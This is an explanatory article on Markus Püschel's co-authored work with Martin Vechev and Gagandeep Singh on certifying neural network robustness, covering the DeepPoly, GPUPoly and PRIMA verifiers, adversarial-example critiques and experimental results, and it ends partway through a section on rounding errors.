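# Markus Püschel's case for certifying neural networks

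## Who made the case, and in which papers?

Neural network certification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove how a neural network will behave on a whole set of inputs, whereas ordinary testing checks inputs one at a time. Markus Püschel, a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, co-wrote six papers in the field between 2018 and 2022. Martin Vechev, another ETH professor, and Gagandeep Singh, who was Vechev's doctoral student when the series began, are co-authors on all six. They argue that networks now help to drive cars and diagnose patients, that tiny changes to an input can make them fail, and that a proof, unlike testing, can rule out such failures. They prove that a network's answer stays the same under small, exactly specified changes to one input, which is narrower than proving that the network is safe.

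### What the proofs are about

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses a picture of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. The picture measures 28 by 28 pixels, so for a computer it is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A neural network classifier is a function that turns those numbers into ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Its answer, called the label, is the digit with the highest score.

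The function consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the pixels by its own weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in these papers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, if a neuron has two input pixels with values 0.8 and 0.3, weights of 1 and −1, and a bias of 0, the sum is 0.5 and so is the output. If the pixels are swapped, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on up to the ten scores. A training procedure adjusts the thousands or millions of weights until the network labels most of its training pictures correctly. The resulting numbers are very hard for a person to interpret.

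If some pixels of the 7 are made slightly lighter and others slightly darker, a person still sees a 7. If the network's highest score moves to another digit, say 2, the altered picture is an adversarial example. Researchers define a small alteration by fixing a number ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any one pixel. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. All the pictures within that limit form the adversarial region of the 7. If the original picture x has pixels xᵢ, the region contains every picture x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all 784 values of i. Mathematicians call this set an L∞ ball. Singh and colleagues point out that even if each pixel could take just two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures to check, a number with 237 digits.

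The network is locally robust at this 7 if it gives the label 7 to every picture in the region. If hⱼ(x′) is the score for digit j, this means that h₇(x′) must be the largest of the ten scores for every x′ in the region. The property is local because it concerns one picture and one ε, so the same network may be robust at this 7 and fragile at the next. Robustness also does not imply accuracy, since a network that labelled every picture a 7 would never change its answer. The ETH group's public tool therefore first checks that the network labels the original picture correctly, and it reports robustness only as a share of the correctly labelled pictures, according to its documentation, SRI Lab's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks*.

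Certification means proving such a property for all inputs in the region. The papers also call it verification, and a program that attempts the proof is a verifier. Most of the verifiers in this series compute an over-approximation of the scores the network can produce, which is a set that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. Suppose that, over the whole region, the score for 7 in this set lies between 4 and 9 and every other score lies between 0 and 3. Then 7 always scores highest, which completes the proof. If the range for 2 reached up to 5, the verifier could not tell whether 7 always scores highest, because the overlap might come only from outputs that the network never produces.

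A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, so when it certifies the 7, no picture in the region gets another label. It is incomplete if it may fail to prove a property that holds. Singh, Gehr and colleagues explain in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that complete verifiers need heavy computation and so can handle only smaller networks. The ETH tool has three possible verdicts on the 7: "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" (with an adversarial example) and "Failed". "Failed" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the network may well be robust.

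### From fast software to program analysis

Püschel came to this work from a different field. He took a diploma in mathematics and then a doctorate in computer science at the University of Karlsruhe, and worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh before joining ETH in 2010. His web page, *Markus Püschel*, lists many grants for SPIRAL, a project on getting computers to write fast code for signal processing tasks such as the Fourier transform. Intel paid for some of this work, to generate routines for its own mathematical library. In 2007 he gave several talks titled "Can We Teach Computers To Write Fast Libraries?" In his CGO 2026 conference profile, *Markus Püschel*, he still lists program generation and software performance first among his interests, with program analysis third, and does not list neural networks.

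The case for certifying neural networks drew on program analysis, which tries to prove facts about every possible run of a program without running it, for instance that the program never writes outside the memory set aside for it. The standard framework is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It tracks sets of values instead of single values. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 11. The kind of set an analyst chooses to allow is called the abstract domain. Intervals take little computation but are imprecise. Polyhedra, which can also record relations between variables such as x ≤ y, are far more precise, but the computation they need grows exponentially in the worst case.

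Püschel brought expertise in fast numerical code to his collaboration with Singh and Vechev, which began with their paper *Making numerical program analysis fast* (2015). From October 2015 to September 2018 he was one of the lead investigators on a Swiss National Science Foundation grant with almost the same name. The three then published *Fast Polyhedra Abstract Domain* (2017), which uses the fact that the variables in a real program usually fall into groups that do not constrain one another, so an analyser can handle each group separately without losing precision. On large benchmarks, including Linux device drivers with more than 50,000 lines of code, their analyser ran between a hundred and a hundred thousand times faster than the best existing ones.

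### From ELINA to the neural network verifiers

The three put their algorithms into a software library called ELINA (ETH Library for Numerical Analysis). Its speed comes partly from splitting variables into groups and partly from low-level techniques used in fast linear algebra, such as processing several numbers with one instruction and storing related data close together in memory. Version 1.0 was released as a public package in April 2018, according to the listing *package elina* (2018).

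By then Vechev's group had already applied abstract interpretation to neural networks, without Püschel. *AI2*, a 2018 paper by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues with Vechev as last author, treats a network as a program to analyse. This is a natural approach, since a ReLU network does little besides multiply, add and take maxima. The paper describes the method as "sound, but incomplete" and cites the 2017 polyhedra paper as the sort of advance the method could draw on. The founding idea of the series is therefore not Püschel's, as he joined at the second step.

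That step was DeepZ, the verifier in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. Singh and colleagues kept AI2's abstract domain, the zonotope (a restricted, symmetrical kind of polyhedron), but replaced its treatment of ReLU, which they judged slow and imprecise. They wrote the outer program in Python and the heavy computations in C, and released the C code as part of ELINA. Later verifiers in the series followed the same pattern. Full polyhedra are unworkable with thousands of neurons, as Singh and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper, so the group designed new domains for networks and added them to the library. From the old program analyser they kept the framework, the code base and the habit of weighing each gain in precision against the computation it requires.

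The verifiers were publicly released together as ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks. The three verdicts above come from its documentation. Every analysis in ERAN runs on ELINA, and ERAN replaces the original AI2.

### The six papers

In order of publication, Püschel's certification papers are these:

- DeepZ (2018), by Singh, Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Püschel and Vechev, introduced tighter zonotope approximations for ReLU and two other activation functions, sigmoid and tanh.
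- DeepPoly (January 2019), by Singh, Gehr, Püschel and Vechev, is the paper with the 7. It bounds each neuron by simple expressions in earlier neurons, and it contains what the authors believed to be the first robustness proofs for rotated images.
- RefineZono (2019) is the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, built by combining fast over-approximation with slower, exact optimisation.
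- kPoly (2019) came from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, who bounded several neurons jointly where earlier methods had treated each one alone.
- GPUPoly (first version 2020, published 2021) is DeepPoly redesigned for graphics processors by Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, so that it could handle networks of about a million neurons.
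- PRIMA (2021, published 2022), by Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, extended joint bounds from ReLU to other activation functions.

The word "sound" in this list needs qualifying because computers round numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs. DeepZ allows for this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The SRI Lab describes ERAN as sound under such rounding, except for the optimisation solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly use. RefinePoly is the ERAN method that uses the joint bounds of kPoly and PRIMA.

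### Who led what

Author order is the best available clue to who did what. Singh is first author on the four papers from 2018 and 2019. Christoph Müller and François Serre share equal credit for GPUPoly, as do Mark Niklas Müller and Gleb Makarchuk for PRIMA. Gehr, the first author of AI2, was a doctoral student in the same lab and is second author on the first three of Püschel's papers. On all six, Püschel is second to last and Vechev is last, the usual positions for senior researchers in computer science.

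Vechev was the more central of the two professors. In SRI Lab's *About me*, he describes himself as the leader of ETH's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab, which developed ERAN. SRI Lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* lists the lab's papers on safe AI from AI2 to early 2021, 18 in all. Vechev is an author of every one and Püschel of five (PRIMA came out too late to be listed). Püschel had no part, for example, in the lab's papers on training networks to be easier to certify.

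Singh's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Automated Reasoning for Programs and Deep Learning* (2020), supports the same conclusion. ETH's library files it under Vechev's unit, and the examiners were Vechev, Patrick Cousot and Clark Barrett, a co-author of an early exact verifier called Reluplex. Püschel was not an examiner. But the thesis presents ELINA and ERAN as two halves of one project, and it was funded by the program analysis grant that Püschel helped to lead. His influence is probably clearest in the work on speed. GPUPoly is especially close to his earlier field, since the chip maker AMD had given him equipment in 2009 to bring SPIRAL to its graphics processors.

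PRIMA appears to be the last certification paper Püschel co-wrote. Singh, who had moved to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign by the time of GPUPoly, continued the work there. Püschel's newer papers in the MaRDI portal's catalogue, *Markus Püschel*, are mostly about signal processing, including a 2024 paper on causal graphs. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on a machine learning contest for working out how genes regulate one another.

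Püschel seems to have made the case for certification only jointly with his co-authors, in the six papers. The keynotes on his web page, which run to 2018, are about fast software, signal processing and the digital revolution at ETH, and the interviews about artificial intelligence in the SRI Lab's news are with Vechev. There is no known interview, talk or policy statement in which Püschel discusses AI safety or the wider risks of AI.

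## Why do the papers say that neural networks need certification?

The authors make their case for certification in the opening paragraphs of each paper, usually in under a page. Singh and colleagues give the fullest version in the DeepPoly paper. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Neural networks now make important decisions in safety-critical fields such as driving and medical diagnosis.
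2. Networks are opaque, so nobody can check one by reading its weights.
3. Networks are brittle, so two nearly identical inputs can get different labels.
4. Even a single input has far too many slightly changed versions to test one by one.
5. Therefore, anyone who wants to rely on a network in such a field needs a way to prove how it behaves on all of those versions at once.

The support for these premises is uneven. For the first, DeepPoly cites one paper on driving and one on medicine, while the introductions to DeepZ and GPUPoly cite nothing. The papers assert the second, that networks are a "black box", without a reference. The third rests on earlier studies and the fourth on a calculation. The conclusion also requires that the errors caused by small changes be among those that endanger passengers and patients, which the papers don't state. Most of the outside criticism is about this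 premise.

### From "considerable interest" to "essential"

The wording grew stronger over the series. The DeepZ paper (2018) describes what researchers were doing, saying that adversarial attacks had led to "considerable interest in formally ensuring robustness". The DeepPoly paper, a few weeks later, says it had become "even more important" that networks behave reliably. The GPUPoly paper (2021) opens by calling certification "essential" to the reliable adoption of networks in safety-critical systems, and the PRIMA paper calls formal verification "critical" for safe and secure adoption.

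None of these four introductions describes an accident, a misdiagnosis or a real attack that a certificate would have prevented, so new evidence of harm does not explain the change. The GPUPoly introduction cites only one study, from 2013, for the claim that networks are vulnerable. Read strictly, "essential" is also hard to reconcile with the first premise, since networks were already being used in driving and medicine without certificates. The claim is presumably that nobody *should* rely on such networks without proof. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and an engineer satisfied with a low measured failure rate could reject it without disputing any of the facts.

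Other researchers make a similar case. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call provable guarantees essential wherever a wrong decision can do serious harm. But they treat certification as one part of safety assurance, which also needs regulation and clear accountability, and they recommend it only for safety- or security-critical uses because it takes a lot of computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by the organisers of the field's annual contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still describes guarantees as essential in safety-critical applications and neural network verification as an open problem.

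### How brittle are the networks?

The most striking example in the papers comes at the start of the GPUPoly paper, where a network correctly labels a small colour photograph of a car. Müller and colleagues then brighten every pixel by 1/255, and the network labels the picture a bird. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this is the smallest change that such a file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person. The change is also uniform, with no carefully designed pattern of lighter and darker pixels. Still, one picture shows only that such errors exist, and Müller and colleagues may have looked through many to find it.

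The papers rely on earlier work for broader evidence. The DeepZ paper, by Singh and colleagues, cites eight studies of attacks. The oldest is a 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which the GPUPoly paper also cites. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), reports that Szegedy's team started with images that a leading classifier labelled correctly and changed its answer with alterations that people typically could not see. Some of the other studies extended attacks to physical objects, or fooled networks whose internals the attacker could not inspect.

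The problem also affects audio. In *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, a talk he gave as a doctoral student, Singh showed an attack that adds a little noise to a recording to make a speech recogniser transcribe any phrase the attacker likes. In another of his examples, a driving network wrongly turns the car right, and it hits a guardrail. The third premise is therefore well supported, and even the critics discussed below accept it.

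### Counting, testing and proof

The papers work out the fourth premise themselves. For the 7 in the DeepPoly paper, just two values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or about 10²³⁶. That figure is low, because at ε = 0.1 a mid-grey pixel in an ordinary image file could take 51 values. The picture of the car has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. With ε = 1/255, each number can go down one step, stay where it is or go up one step, so there are 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. A computer that had checked a trillion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁰.

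This rules out checking every picture, but a tester can still learn a lot from a sample. Suppose the tester draws 10,000 pictures at random from the region around the 7 and the network labels them all correctly. The tester can then be 95% confident that the network mislabels fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the pictures in the region, however many there are. That may well be good enough for random noise. But 3 in 10,000 of 10²³⁶ pictures is more than 10²³² possible errors, and an attacker needs to find only one. So the size of the region is a strong argument for proof mainly when someone is looking for the worst case.

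Attack programs search for adversarial examples. They typically compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel so that a wrong label gains on the right one as quickly as possible, then take a small step that way and repeat. If the attack succeeds, the network is not robust at that picture. If it fails, either there is no adversarial example or the search missed it. A sound proof removes this doubt for the whole region, but if the proof attempt fails, the doubt remains. On a slide comparing attacks with proofs, Singh describes attacks as "Like testing, no full guarantees".

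Researchers repeatedly proposed networks that withstood the known attacks, and then somebody devised a better attack. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found to be less robust than first reported. This record is arguably the best reason to want proofs, but the ETH authors say little about it. The DeepZ introduction has one sentence on an attack against which adversarial training occasionally made networks less robust, and the DeepPoly and GPUPoly introductions do not discuss broken defences.

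The papers do not claim that proofs make testing unnecessary. The DeepZ paper calls adversarial training "orthogonal" to certification, meaning that a developer can do both, and Singh and colleagues run their verifier on networks trained this way. They also use ordinary test sets, taking the first 100 images from each and attempting a proof around each image. A successful proof covers every picture in one region, but the regions are still a sample, so the percentage of images verified is itself a kind of test result.

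The contest scoring also rewards both attacks and proofs. Ladner and colleagues give a tool 10 points for proving a true property and 10 for finding a valid counterexample to a false one. A tool gets no points if it reaches no verdict and loses 150 if its answer is wrong.

### When did the group start to say "trustworthy AI"?

In public, the group described its aims more broadly. On its project page, titled "Safe Artificial Intelligence", SRI Lab says it aims to build "safe and robust" systems. Singh's talk, which has nearly the same title and lists Püschel as a collaborator, starts with self-driving cars, voice assistants and translation before narrowing to certification.

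The phrase "trustworthy AI" seems to have come later, and from Vechev's side. It does not occur in the DeepZ paper or in the introductions to DeepPoly, GPUPoly and PRIMA. In January 2021 ETH Zurich (2021) used "reliable and trustworthy AI" in a notice about LatticeFlow, a company spun off from the lab's work. The lab also changed how it described its course, formerly titled "Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence". In an early description, SRI Lab promised "reliable and explainable" models. By the autumn of 2021, when Vechev was teaching the course, the description used the phrase "robust, fair and trustworthy AI" (SRI Lab, 2021).

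As the label came to cover more topics, certification became a smaller part of it. SRI Lab's 2025 course page lists reliability, security, privacy and robustness as core challenges in achieving trustworthy AI. Four of the course's thirteen lectures deal at least partly with certification, and much of the rest is about privacy and language models. The lab's current home page describes its field as "reliable, secure, and trustworthy machine learning", with an emphasis on large language models. There is no sign that Püschel used the phrase himself.

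### Are tiny pixel changes a real danger?

For a wrong label to cause a crash, the altered image has to reach the network, the car has to act on the label, and the rest of the system has to miss the mistake. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard camera image in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, and they call it potentially unsafe "if there is no fallback safety measure". The ETH introductions do not explain how a wrong label would lead to a crash, and they give no example of a harmful error in medicine.

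Gilmer and colleagues raised the main objection in July 2018, before most of the series had appeared. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had also co-written a brittleness study that the DeepZ and DeepPoly papers cite. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and could not find a compelling one. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera. A limit on how much pixel values may change also doesn't match what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it counts as a large change.

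Gilmer and colleagues' best-known case is the stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss one could work out a subtle pattern of stickers, but putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down is far easier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues add that a classifier that resists imperceptible changes but does worse on ordinary signs is not obviously an improvement. They describe the altered signs in one well-known study, by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, as "far from subtle". In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that "only slightly modifying" an input can fool a network.

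Gilmer and colleagues aimed their objection at work that claims to improve security, and they exempted research with other motives. The objection applies to the ETH papers insofar as they discuss attacks and adversaries without saying who the attacker is or what access the attacker has. But the DeepPoly and GPUPoly introductions also call for reliable behaviour in general, which matters even if nobody is attacking. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) argues explicitly that real inputs contain sensor noise and uncleaned data, so a network should tolerate small changes whatever their cause. A certificate has an advantage here because it covers every pattern of noise up to ε, and the user need not know which patterns are likely. But random noise seldom produces the worst case, and testing a large sample of noisy pictures might give enough assurance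 with much less computation.

Recent work on traffic signs supports both sides. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patches that look like advertising logos or graffiti but that recognition systems mistake for traffic signs. The attack worked on two commercial systems in production cars, so the danger to driving is more than hypothetical. But a patch replaces part of the scene, and a certificate for small changes to every pixel does not cover that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) views small-change guarantees more favorably than Gilmer and colleagues did, and accepts them as useful against malicious attacks. But it argues that many applications face a different problem, such as a change in the weather.

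Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a separate criticism in *Position*, that a certificate does not show that the label is right. This would hold even if attackers did keep to tiny changes. Researchers know the correct label of every test image in their experiments, but nobody has labelled the pictures a car's camera takes on the road. If a sticker has already made the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, a verifier could certify "speed limit" for every picture within ε of the doctored one. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" if users take the word "guarantee" at face value. They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but worry that such protection will make developers complacent about other safeguards.

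### Can the same methods prove other things?

The ETH authors partly answer the complaint about tiny changes. In the GPUPoly paper, Müller and colleagues test only changes in pixel intensity, but they say the verifier can also certify fairness, safety conditions and robustness to geometric changes. In the PRIMA paper, Müller and colleagues give a similar list and add changes to sound. Singh and colleagues had already gone beyond separate pixel changes in the DeepPoly paper, which includes proofs for rotated images.

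The reply is a good one mathematically. A verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the set does not have to consist of tiny pixel changes. Singh's talk includes the example of a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Its inputs are sensor readings, and the set is a range of values the sensors might produce. This example doesn't depend on an attacker, and the property is linked to safety much more directly than in the example of the car and the bird.

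Somebody has to describe the set precisely, though, which is easier for rotation than for fog or graffiti because rotation follows a formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes training a second network to generate realistic changes and including that network in the property to be proved. The guarantee is only as good as the second network. Even this would not help with the stop sign that somebody has knocked over, because the picture contains no sign for the classifier to recognise, so safety has to come from some other part of the car.

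## How does a certificate work, and what have the experiments proved?

Given a precisely described set of inputs, a verifier has to work out which outputs the network can produce. Abstract interpretation does this one operation at a time. For each weighted sum or ReLU, the verifier has a rule that takes a set containing every value that can go in and returns a set containing every value that can come out. If each rule is sound, the final set contains every output the network can produce, but sets simple enough to compute with tend to add impossible values at every layer.

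### DeepPoly on a network with two pixels

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues work through a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is a picture with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Real pixels run from 0 to 1, but negative values make a better illustration. The network outputs two scores, x₁₁ and x₁₂. The aim is to prove that the same score is higher for every such picture, which means that they all get the same label.

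| Value | How the network computes it | DeepPoly's range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x₅ | ReLU of x₃ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₆ | ReLU of x₄ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x₉ | ReLU of x₇ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁₀ | ReLU of x₈ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁₁ (first score) | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | 1 to 5.5 | 1 to 5 |
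| x₁₂ (second score) | x₁₀ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The ranges of the two scores overlap, because the first can be as low as 1 and the second as high as 2. Going by the ranges alone, the difference x₁₁ − x₁₂ could be anything from −1 to 5.5, which doesn't prove that either score is always higher. But both scores contain x₁₀, which cancels when we subtract the second from the first, leaving x₉ + 1.

DeepPoly can make use of this because it stores more than a range for each value. It also stores one lower and one upper bound written in terms of earlier values, and it substitutes these bounds into one another until only the pixels are left. Here x₉ equals x₇, which is never negative, and x₇ is x₅ + x₆. The next step back goes through two ReLUs, whose inputs x₃ and x₄ can be positive or negative. The graph of a ReLU bends at zero, so DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines. If the input x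 lies between l and u, the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is either 0 or x, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. With l = −2 and u = 2 the areas are equal and DeepPoly picks 0, which gives

0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1.

Adding the upper bounds gives x₅ + x₆ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2. Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, the right-hand side is x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. So x₉ lies between 0 and 3, and the difference between the scores lies between 1 and 4. The first score is therefore always higher, and the network is robust on the whole region. For a network that recognises ten digits, DeepPoly must show in the same way that nine differences are positive.

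Using both lower lines for a ReLU would be more precise. But a sum of p such neurons could then have 2ᵖ different lower bounds, so Singh and colleagues allow only one lower line per neuron.

### Why can the proof fail on a robust network?

The true difference between the scores never exceeds 3, so DeepPoly's upper limit of 4 is too high. This doesn't affect the proof, which needs only the lower limit. But if the network added 3.5 to its second score, that score would exceed the first by at least 0.5 on every picture. DeepPoly would still allow x₉ to reach 3, so it would calculate that the second score could be 0.5 lower than the first, and it would report no proof.

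The error comes from treating x₅ and x₆ separately. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons output 1, but the upper line for each allows 1.5. One remedy is to split the problem into cases by the signs of x₃ and x₄. Within each case, both ReLUs are straight lines, which the verifier can represent exactly. All four cases give x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2, which completes the proof. But 100 neurons of uncertain sign could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. kPoly and PRIMA instead bound small groups of neurons jointly. In this example, a joint bound of x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2 would complete the proof without splitting it into cases.

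Singh and colleagues note that dividing the input region into smaller and smaller parts could also make DeepPoly complete, though they don't do this in their main experiments.

### What did DeepPoly prove?

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on 100 test images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. With samples of that size, a result of 69% has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points as an estimate for the whole test set.

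That result was for an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) at ε = 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. DeepZ proved 46% on the same network. The gap was wider on networks with smooth activation functions. On one tanh network, at ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% and DeepZ proved 1%.

On the largest network, which had 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepPoly's success rate was 97% at ε = 0.1. DeepZ matched that rate in a third of the time. The network had been trained with DiffAI, which uses a verifier's bounds during training to make the finished network easier to certify. On a smaller network trained the same way, DeepPoly's success rate fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 78% at 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. At ε = 0.3, a mid-grey pixel may become nearly black or nearly white, a change anybody would notice.

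The colour photographs were much harder to certify. Singh and colleagues give results for three ordinary CIFAR10 networks at ε = 0.001, where DeepPoly proved 65%, 53% and 84%. One brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004, so these regions contain no other picture that an ordinary image file could store, and the proofs don't cover the one-step brightening that changed the classification from car to bird. They might still be useful if software rescales or filters a picture before it reaches the network.

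Singh and colleagues proved that a network with 610 hidden neurons still classifies one picture of a 3 correctly if every pixel first changes by up to 0.001 and the picture then turns by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. DeepPoly needs a lowest and highest value for each pixel. If one set of limits covers all 110 degrees, it also includes a huge number of pictures that no rotation produces, and the proof fails. The researchers therefore cut the range into 220 slices of half a degree, computed the limits for each slice from 300 finer pieces, and ran DeepPoly on every slice. The proof took about eight minutes. It shows that the method can handle a visible change, but one picture is not enough to tell how often it would succeed.

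### How did GPUPoly reach a million neurons?

On one network with 230,000 neurons, Müller and colleagues report a median time of 309 seconds for DeepPoly and 4.54 milliseconds for GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. Much of the gain comes from no longer tracing a neuron's bounds back through the network once they show that the input to its ReLU cannot change sign, because the ReLU is then already exact.

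The largest tests used the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR10. Three of the results show how much depends on training. PGD in the table is a form of adversarial training.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly labelled | Proved robust | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
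| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The last row is the million-neuron result. The proofs are fast and cover changes of up to eight brightness steps, but the network labels only 356 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. The first network is right more than twice as often, but its proofs take minutes and cover changes of only half a brightness step. Müller and colleagues also found that a small number of proofs on the DiffAI networks took orders of magnitude longer than the rest, which the median does not reflect.

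They acknowledge the "substantial drop" in accuracy and hope that more precise verifiers will lead to better training methods. PRIMA goes further and describes normally trained networks as the more relevant and challenging test. This seems right, since few people would choose a classifier that is wrong on most photographs, even if its errors are stable.

### Tests and proofs on the same network

PRIMA's results on a normally trained MNIST network show most clearly what testing and proof each contribute. The network has five layers of 100 neurons, and ε is 0.026, or between six and seven brightness steps. Of the first 1,000 test images:

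- the network labels 960 correctly;
- for 118 of these there is a known adversarial example, so at most 842 can be robust;
- PRIMA proves that 510 are robust, in an average of 159 seconds each;
- the other 332 remain undecided.

So the network is robust on somewhere between 51% and 84% of the images, but the exact figure is unknown.

The certified share also depends heavily on the verifier. Müller and colleagues found that on this network, fast methods like DeepPoly certified only about 16% of the images, while kPoly certified 44%. A low score may therefore mean that the network is fragile or just that the verifier is imprecise. Comparing two networks fairly requires the same verifier with the same settings.

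PRIMA gets its better results by trying fast methods first. It starts with DeepPoly's bounds. If they are not enough, it adds joint bounds on groups of neurons, usually three at a time, and passes everything to a linear programming solver, a program that finds the smallest possible difference between two scores under a list of linear constraints. If that fails too, it tightens the bounds on single neurons and treats some of them exactly. In a trial on the first 100 images, the fastest setting proved 21 in under three seconds each, and the slowest proved 60 in about three minutes each. Another 30 were still undecided.

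On one CIFAR10 network, PRIMA left no correctly labelled image undecided. It proved 248 images robust at ε = 8/255, and an attack had succeeded on the other 42. But the network had been trained with a method designed to make proofs easy, and it labelled only 290 of 1,000 images correctly.

### What does the steering experiment prove?

PRIMA also reports the group's one experiment on driving. Müller and colleagues used DAVE, a network design from the chip maker NVIDIA that takes a picture from a car's camera and returns a steering angle. It has about 107,000 neurons and 27 million connections, and each picture consists of 39,600 numbers. They trained the network on 31,834 pictures from a public driving dataset released by Udacity, an online education company, and used adversarial training to make it more robust. They then analysed every twentieth picture in a test set of 1,974, about 99 in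 all.

The network returns an angle rather than a label, so PRIMA computes a range that contains every angle the network could return for a slightly altered picture. The certified error is the distance from the correct angle to the farthest angle in that range, averaged over the pictures.

| | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on unaltered pictures | 7.37° | 7.37° |
| Average error under the attack used | 9.41° | 11.46° |
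| Average error certified by GPUPoly | 10.35° | 18.35° |
| Average error certified by PRIMA | 10.17° | 17.05° |

At ε = 1/255 the result is quite precise. The attack shows that changes of one brightness step can raise the average error to at least 9.41°, and PRIMA proves that they cannot raise it above 10.17°. GPUPoly's limit is almost as low and took 1.55 seconds per picture, compared with 154 for PRIMA. At two steps, the gap between the error the attack reaches and the proven limit grows to more than five degrees, so the true worst case is much less certain. The ranges were also much wider for pictures with poor light or contrast.

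These are averages, so the error on a single picture may be well above 10.17°. The experiment also doesn't establish how large an error is safe, which depends on the speed, the road and how long the error lasts. The network was already wrong by 7.37° on average on unaltered pictures, which accounts for most of the certified error.

In a moving car, each steering command changes what the camera records next, so a small error might correct itself or grow until the car leaves its lane. Sasaki et al. (2026), in their report on a contest for verifying control systems that contain neural networks, distinguish such "closed-loop" behaviour from "open-loop" properties of a network by itself. The steering certificate is open-loop, so to prove that a car stays in its lane, a verifier would also need a model of the car, the road and the camera.

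Even so, this is the closest these experiments come to the uses that motivate them. DeepPoly and GPUPoly both mention medical diagnosis in their introductions but test only MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. PRIMA adds only the driving data, so none of the three tests a medical system.

### Can rounding errors break a proof?

Because computers round numbers, the order of a calculation can affect the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A network does millions of such additions, and if its top two scores are nearly equal, the accumulated error can change the label.

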